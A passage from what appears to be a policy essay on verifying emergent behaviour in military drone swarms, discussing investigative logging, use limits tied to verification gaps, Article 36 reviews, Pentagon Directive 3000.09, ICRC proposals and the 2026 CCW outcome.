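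The designer needs to understand the most, because she has to change the rules without causing a new failure. Knowing that drone 7 misidentified a tractor is of limited use to her, since some drone will always misidentify something. She needs to know why one drone's mistake caused twelve others to move, and how weak the attraction must be to prevent this.

### How far good logging goes

An optimist could argue that good logging largely solves the problem of understanding a swarm afterwards. Flight recorders made aircraft accidents much easier to explain, and a swarm even has an advantage over an airliner because every surviving drone has its own record of the mission. The logs also need little storage. If each drone records 10 kilobytes a second of positions, messages and controller states, twenty drones produce 360 megabytes in total in half an hour, which fits on an ordinary memory card.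 Rerunning a drone's software with the same inputs can also reproduce its decisions exactly, which is impossible with a human pilot.

This argument is convincing for a trial on a range. The engineers have the program, recover nearly every drone, and can fly the mission again if the simulator's result is doubtful. If they still cannot explain a failure of hand-written rules, poor logging or too little effort is a more likely reason than anything mysterious about emergence. The general claim that nobody can understand a swarm after a mission is therefore too strong.

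This argument is less convincing for combat. Sending the basic logs of twenty drones to the ground takes only about 1.6 megabits a second, but adding video at 5 megabits a second from each would take another 100, over a link that the enemy is trying to jam. The video is needed to tell whether a drone saw a truck or a tractor. The drones that reached the target may have exploded on it, and nobody can repeat the mission against the same enemy. Even complete logs contain only what the sensors detected, so they may not show a family sheltering behind a wall.

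Before it goes to war, an armed force can test how well investigators find a fault in a swarm when some of the logs are lost. On a range, one team plants a fault, such as a wrong coordinate in two drones or an attraction setting that is too strong. After the flight, the team deletes the logs of the drones that an enemy would probably have destroyed. A second team, which hasn't been told what the fault was, then looks for it in the remaining logs. Some flights should have no planted fault, to measure how often the second team reports one that wasn't there.

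## Turning gaps in verification into limits on use

Verification will give an armed force good evidence about some missions and little or none about others. The force may know that ten drones can safely search open fields for ten minutes in light wind, but not know what fifty would do over a town in a gale. It can restrict the swarm to missions that the evidence covers, rather than fielding it everywhere or scrapping it.

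A verification gap is a requirement or operating condition for which the evidence does not show that the swarm behaves acceptably. A use limit restricts where, when, for how long, against what or under what supervision the swarm may operate.

### Matching limits to gaps

A planner can start from the mission the commander wants, list its requirements and the conditions the drones will meet, and look for the test, proof or record that covers each item. If nothing covers an item, she can gather more evidence, change the mission to avoid the problem, or limit the harm a failure could cause. The table lists a limit for each common gap and the evidence that would justify lifting that limit.

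| Gap | Limit | Evidence that would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered only one kind of ground | **Area:** fly only over similar ground, with a buffer around it | Trials on the new ground, including with jamming and false satellite signals |
| No test lasted as long as the mission | **Duration:** fly no longer than the tests did | Enough clean runs at full mission length |
| Group behaviour may change abruptly at an untested size | **Swarm size:** stay within the range of sizes tested | Tests with real drones at the new size, or a proof for all sizes whose assumptions fit the mission |
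| Nobody knows how often the drones confuse military and civilian objects | **Target type:** attack only objects that are hard to confuse with civilian ones, such as warships | Recognition tests with civilian lookalikes and decoys, in each kind of weather |
| Nobody knows how often the swarm strikes the wrong thing | **Civilians:** use it only where there are none | A measured rate of wrong strikes, low enough to make the risk to civilians acceptable |
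| The swarm may choose a wrong target without warning | **Human approval:** a person confirms every strike | Trials in which the swarm's own choices are at least as accurate as those of operators on the same missions |
| Engineers cannot bound the group's behaviour or explain its failures | **Unarmed roles only** | Clean runs at the required rate, and investigators who find planted faults from incomplete logs |
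| The operator cannot foresee how the swarm will carry out a broadcast order | **Behavioural control** instead of ensemble-level control | Tests or model checks covering the full range of orders an operator may give |

The planner then has to check the restricted mission again, because a limit can create a new gap. For example, drones that must stop after ten minutes may come down on a road. A library of behaviours also needs testing. If no limit can close a gap, the swarm should fly unarmed or not at all.

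When the evidence required to raise a limit is written down in advance, engineers know what they have to show, and a commander who wants fifty drones instead of ten cannot get them just by insisting that the mission is important.

### Limits that hold whatever the swarm does

Some limits work even if nobody can predict the swarm. A drone cannot get further from its release point than

top speed × flight time.

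A drone limited to 15 m/s can be at most 900 metres from its launch point after one minute and 9 km after ten. These limits hold for every drone in the swarm, whatever behaviour emerges, provided that something enforces the maximum speed and flight time.

Cutting the time by a factor of ten cuts the area within reach by a factor of 100, from about 254 square kilometres to 2.5. In farmland with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, the number of people within reach falls from about 12,700 to about 130. An army might be able to evacuate 130 people, or at least find out where they are.

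The calculation needs a margin for wind. Suppose that a hospital is 3 km from the release point and the drones are allowed to fly for three minutes. At 15 m/s over the ground, they can cover only 2.7 km. But if 15 m/s is their speed through the air, a 5 m/s tailwind raises their ground speed to 20 m/s, and they could reach the hospital in two and a half minutes. A two-minute limit keeps them within 2.4 km in the same wind. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 120 metres might travel another 100 metres as it falls, so it could land about 2.5 km from the release point.

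Unlike a geofence, a timer still works when false satellite signals give every drone the wrong position, but it can fail if the software has a fault. A small battery adds a physical limit, though a drone that has dropped a heavy bomb will fly longer on the same charge.

Arming only some of the drones works in much the same way. If three of the twenty carry one bomb each, the other seventeen can still search, but the swarm can cause at most three explosions, however the drones divide up the work.

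These limits cap how much harm the drones can do and how far it can spread. They do not ensure that the drones choose the right target, so three bombs within 900 metres could still kill a family.

### Limits that depend on recognition and judgement

A limit on target type is harder to enforce, because it relies on the same recognition software that may be at fault. It helps most when the permitted objects look unlike anything civilian and stay military. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A drone might recognize the bus correctly and still attack it after the soldiers have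 left.

An operator can properly review only a limited number of possible strikes at a time. If twenty drones each report a possible target within the same minute and the operator needs 15 seconds to examine each picture, the last drone waits about five minutes. An operator under fire may start approving strikes after hardly looking at the pictures. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of the individual robots in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive. Approving a strike is less work than steering a drone, but an operator still can't keep up when enough drones find targets at once. With only three armed drones, the longest wait would be 45 seconds, so capping the number of armed drones makes human approval more realistic.

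Behavioural control makes the swarm easier to foresee but does not prevent an attack on the wrong target, as the Golden Horde test showed.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict has no rule specific to swarms, but its general rules apply to them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

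The words "some or all" make the review a natural place to limit use. Reviewers could approve a swarm for attacking warships on the open sea but not for use in towns, though they would need evidence about the whole group to do this. A change to the coordination rules might also call for a new review. But the Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them, so outsiders seldom know what reviewers saw or what conditions they set.

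Once a weapon is in service, the rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders must apply both rules before they know the result, so they need a reasonable expectation of what the weapon will do.

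A verification gap makes it difficult for a commander to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. If his only evidence is thirty flights without an error, the swarm might almost never bomb the wrong building, or it might do so on one mission in twelve. The law sets no number for "excessive", but he cannot weigh the risk sensibly with so little idea of its size. He can avoid most of this calculation if the swarm is used only where it cannot reach civilians.

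The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes this reasoning further. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess the lawfulness of every strike the weapon could make in its area of operation while it is active. It considers this feasible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes.

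For a swarm that can fly for ten minutes, the assessment would cover everything the drones might attack in 254 square kilometres. Taken literally, this test is stricter than the one gunners face, because they don't have to check everywhere a stray shell might land. The ICRC softens the test by asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes. States that find even this too demanding still have to explain how they would judge an attack without considering its possible targets.

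The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves a gap, because it excludes weapons that fly by themselves but attack only targets chosen by a person. Twenty drones could coordinate entirely by emergent behaviour and still fall outside the proposed rules if an operator picks every target. That is reasonable for target selection, but other rules would have to cover the risk of such drones straying or colliding.

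### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but its own policy requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) also sets rules for testing. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023.

The directive requires engineers to put autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through realistic tests, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot list unanticipated behaviour in advance, so a sensible reading is that they must search for it, for instance with methods like the one Wei and colleagues used on flocking robots. The tests must also reflect an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the system changes after initial operational testing, testers must run further tests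 and identify any new operating states.

Several limits in the table have counterparts in the directive. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and failure rates reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It makes an undersecretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets no threshold itself. Two testing teams could therefore follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same swarm.

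Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different three before fielding. The exceptions matter for swarms:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review.
- Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against equipment such as missiles. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exception covers urgent or saturation attacks. A defensive swarm could qualify.
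- The whole directive excludes unarmed platforms, so its rule on emergent behaviour would not apply to an unarmed search swarm, even if artillery fires at whatever the swarm finds.
- In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing rules.

The wording of a broadcast order could determine whether a swarm counts as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank, which is too general. "Attack the column on the north road" might be a semi-autonomous use, and "attack any tank in the valley" an autonomous one. With emergent coordination, the drones might move similarly after either order, but only the second would let them select which tanks to attack.

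Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development. Congress has since paid more attention to the directive. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, catalogued by AGORA, concerns the notification of waivers under it. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have also introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own as it can its directive.

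### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva decision

The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2026 position paper describes these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Weapons that use machine learning to change how they function after activation are a particular concern. The paper also lists swarm technology among the developments that could erode existing legal restrictions.

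The word "sufficiently" leaves room for argument about emergent swarms. A swarm with fixed rules, tested at its full size and confined to a small area without people, might fall outside the ban even if nobody could predict a single drone's path. A swarm that learns during the mission would be much less likely to. Whether the ban applied would depend on the evidence for the particular design and mission, as in the table.

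The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants effective human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Governments have been discussing such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. By August 2026, their group of experts had a draft that would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. In a working paper, the ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but criticised it for containing no ban on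 targeting people and for no longer restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature.

On 21 November 2026, the treaty's member states gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference works by consensus and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

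The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president asked for bans and restrictions by 2026, and they renewed the appeal in August (Al-Monitor, 2026). States will miss that deadline by at least two years. Until states agree on international rules, any new limits on swarms will have to come from national policy, legal reviews and commanders.

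### The argument for strict limits

The case for limits does not depend on a treaty. It can be put as follows:

1. An armed force should use a weapon on a mission only if it has good reason to expect that wrongful harm will stay within acceptable bounds.
2. If a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions, that reason must rest on evidence about the whole swarm in conditions like those of the mission, or on limits that bound the harm regardless.
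3. For many missions that armed forces want swarms to carry out, the evidence about the whole swarm does not yet exist.
4. Therefore, armed forces should confine swarms to missions that the evidence covers or that enforced limits make acceptably safe.

The second premise has the strongest support. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, one drone's position error made another crash, which shows why evidence about single drones is not enough. The third premise is true of the public record, but an armed force may have unpublished tests, so this premise supports showing reviewers the results as well as withholding the swarm from use.

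The first premise is the most open to dispute because it leaves open how good a "good reason" must be. A workable standard has to be weaker than proof, which would rule out every weapon, but stricter than a commander's confidence, which would restrict almost nothing. It has to specify a failure rate and a level of confidence, with stricter values for missions where more people could die.

The argument supports strict limits rather than a ban. It is strongest for armed swarms that combine ensemble-level control with emergent coordination, and it allows the limits to loosen as evidence accumulates.

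### Four objections

Human troops and other weapons are unpredictable too. Soldiers panic, misread maps and shoot the wrong people, and gunners don't know exactly where each shell will land. It would therefore be unfair to require a swarm to be perfectly predictable.

Gunners can't predict exactly where one shell will land, but they have tables, based on many test firings, of how widely shells scatter, so they know how far from their own troops to aim. Nobody yet has comparable figures for most swarms. Armies also restrict human soldiers, with rules of engagement and areas where they may not fire. But twenty soldiers are less likely to make the same mistake at once than twenty drones with the same fault, which may all fail together.

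The objection succeeds against limits that ignore what weapon would be used instead. Suppose a rocket barrage is known to kill civilians on 5% of missions, and a swarm has flown thirty missions without killing any. The swarm may well be safer, but thirty missions are too few to prove it. Forbidding the swarm could lead to more civilian deaths if the commander fires the rockets instead. He has a good reason to start by using the swarm where a failure would do little harm, and to record the results.

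**Limits remove the resilience that militaries buy swarms for.** In *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, Daniel Trusilo argues that emergence can make individual drones less predictable but the swarm more reliable. If one drone falls, others take over in ways nobody planned. The drones' unpredictability also makes the swarm harder to defend against.

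A cap on swarm size can make a mission more likely to fail. If a mission needs twelve working drones and each has a 70% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a swarm of twenty has an 89% chance of keeping at least twelve, while a swarm of fifteen has only a 30% chance. Requiring human approval has a different drawback, because it makes the swarm depend on a link that the enemy can jam.

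Limits on area, flight time and the number of bombs take away much less, because the drones can still divide the work and replace one another within those limits. Trusilo's point is also conceptual and not backed by measurements. By reliability he means that the swarm achieves its objective. A swarm can do that and still hit the wrong things, for example by bombing everything that resembles the radar it was sent to destroy.

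**Opponents may not comply.** An army that waits for approval before each strike could lose to one that does not. Treaties don't remove this worry. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a success, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Limits based on a lack of evidence partly benefit the army that adopts them, because drones that stray may hit its own soldiers whether or not the enemy is reckless. The objection is stronger against requiring human approval, which takes time even when the swarm works well. An army could relax approval first for defence against incoming missiles and drones, where seconds matter and the targets carry no people. The Pentagon's exceptions already tend in this direction. Early agreement can also help, and the ICRC points out that states banned blinding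 lasers before armies used them widely.

**Compliance is hard to check.** An inspector can't tell from a drone's casing whether a person approves its strikes, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. States also don't agree on what they would be checking, since, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

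This problem is more serious for some limits than for others. Outsiders can often count the drones in an attack, see where they went and examine the wreckage for explosives. They might estimate the maximum flight time from a captured battery, but they couldn't tell whether other drones carried a bigger one. They have little chance of checking whether a human gave approval or which control architecture the swarm used, because the flights could look identical regardless. Negotiators who want a verifiable treaty therefore have reason to favour limits on area, duration, numbers and weapons. A national reviewer has access to the software and the logs, so she can enforce all the limits in the table on her own country's forces.

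### Have the predictions come true?

The 2018 chapter predicted that nobody would trust an unpredictable swarm with lives, and the 2020 UNIDIR study predicted strict limits on military use until people could verify swarms' emergent behaviour. Neither set a date or defined "strict", so almost any restriction could count as a success, and a fair test would require a definition of failure.

The 2018 prediction would fail if an armed force used an emergent swarm in combat without first showing that its behaviour stays within bounds. Ukraine's combat use of small groups of drones running Swarmer's software counts against the prediction, because no public test shows how reliably the groups behave. The case does not settle the question, because Ukraine may have unpublished results, and three drones guided by a reconnaissance drone may involve little emergence.

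At first glance, the 2020 prediction has been more accurate. The groups used in combat were small, and people gave the command to engage. Autonomous weapons in general operate under limits like those in the table. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always under human supervision. But it also sees recent trends towards loosening these constraints.

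Restraint of this kind does not show that verification gaps caused it. At least four explanations would lead to small, supervised swarms.

| Explanation | What would support it | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Verification gaps hold armed forces back | A force shelves a working swarm until it has tested the group's behaviour | No clear case |
| Large swarms do not work well enough yet | Swarms grow as radios and software improve, with no new safety evidence | Eight drones at most in reported combat use, against 25 in tests; jamming limits communication |
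| Simpler methods do the job | Forces send many drones that do not coordinate | Russian attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones |
| Law or policy forbids wider use | Reviewers refuse a swarm or attach conditions | Rules exist, but reviews are rarely public |

Technical difficulty and simpler methods are better-supported explanations than verification gaps. A force that can overwhelm air defences with hundreds of drones on assigned routes has little need to solve emergent coordination. Even the human command to engage has other possible explanations, such as an officer's wish to save bombs for good targets.

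War also creates pressure to test less. Ukrainian and Russian units adopt new drone technology every few months, which leaves no time for the thousands of clean runs that a demanding requirement would take. In the United States, a waiver can bypass senior review in urgent cases. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon was hurrying to organize a new command only two months after the defence secretary had proposed it. This is weak evidence about swarms, because a command can be set up long before it has any to deploy, but it does suggest that doubts about verification are not limiting demand for autonomous weapons.

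Limits may also come only after a weapon has caused harm. Anti-personnel mines were already in wide use when states moved from restricting them to banning them because of their indiscriminate effects. A mine's mechanism is simple and predictable, but its user does not know who will step on it. If swarms follow the same course, strict limits will come as the UNIDIR study predicted, but later than it predicted, after swarms have caused harm.

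An armed force with a fifty-drone swarm that already works well in exercises would give clearer evidence of whether verification gaps limit use. They do if the force keeps the swarm out of combat until it has passed its tests as a group. If the force instead sends the swarm into battle as soon as its radios can cope with jamming, the radios' earlier vulnerability probably explains more of the restraint seen so far than verification gaps do.
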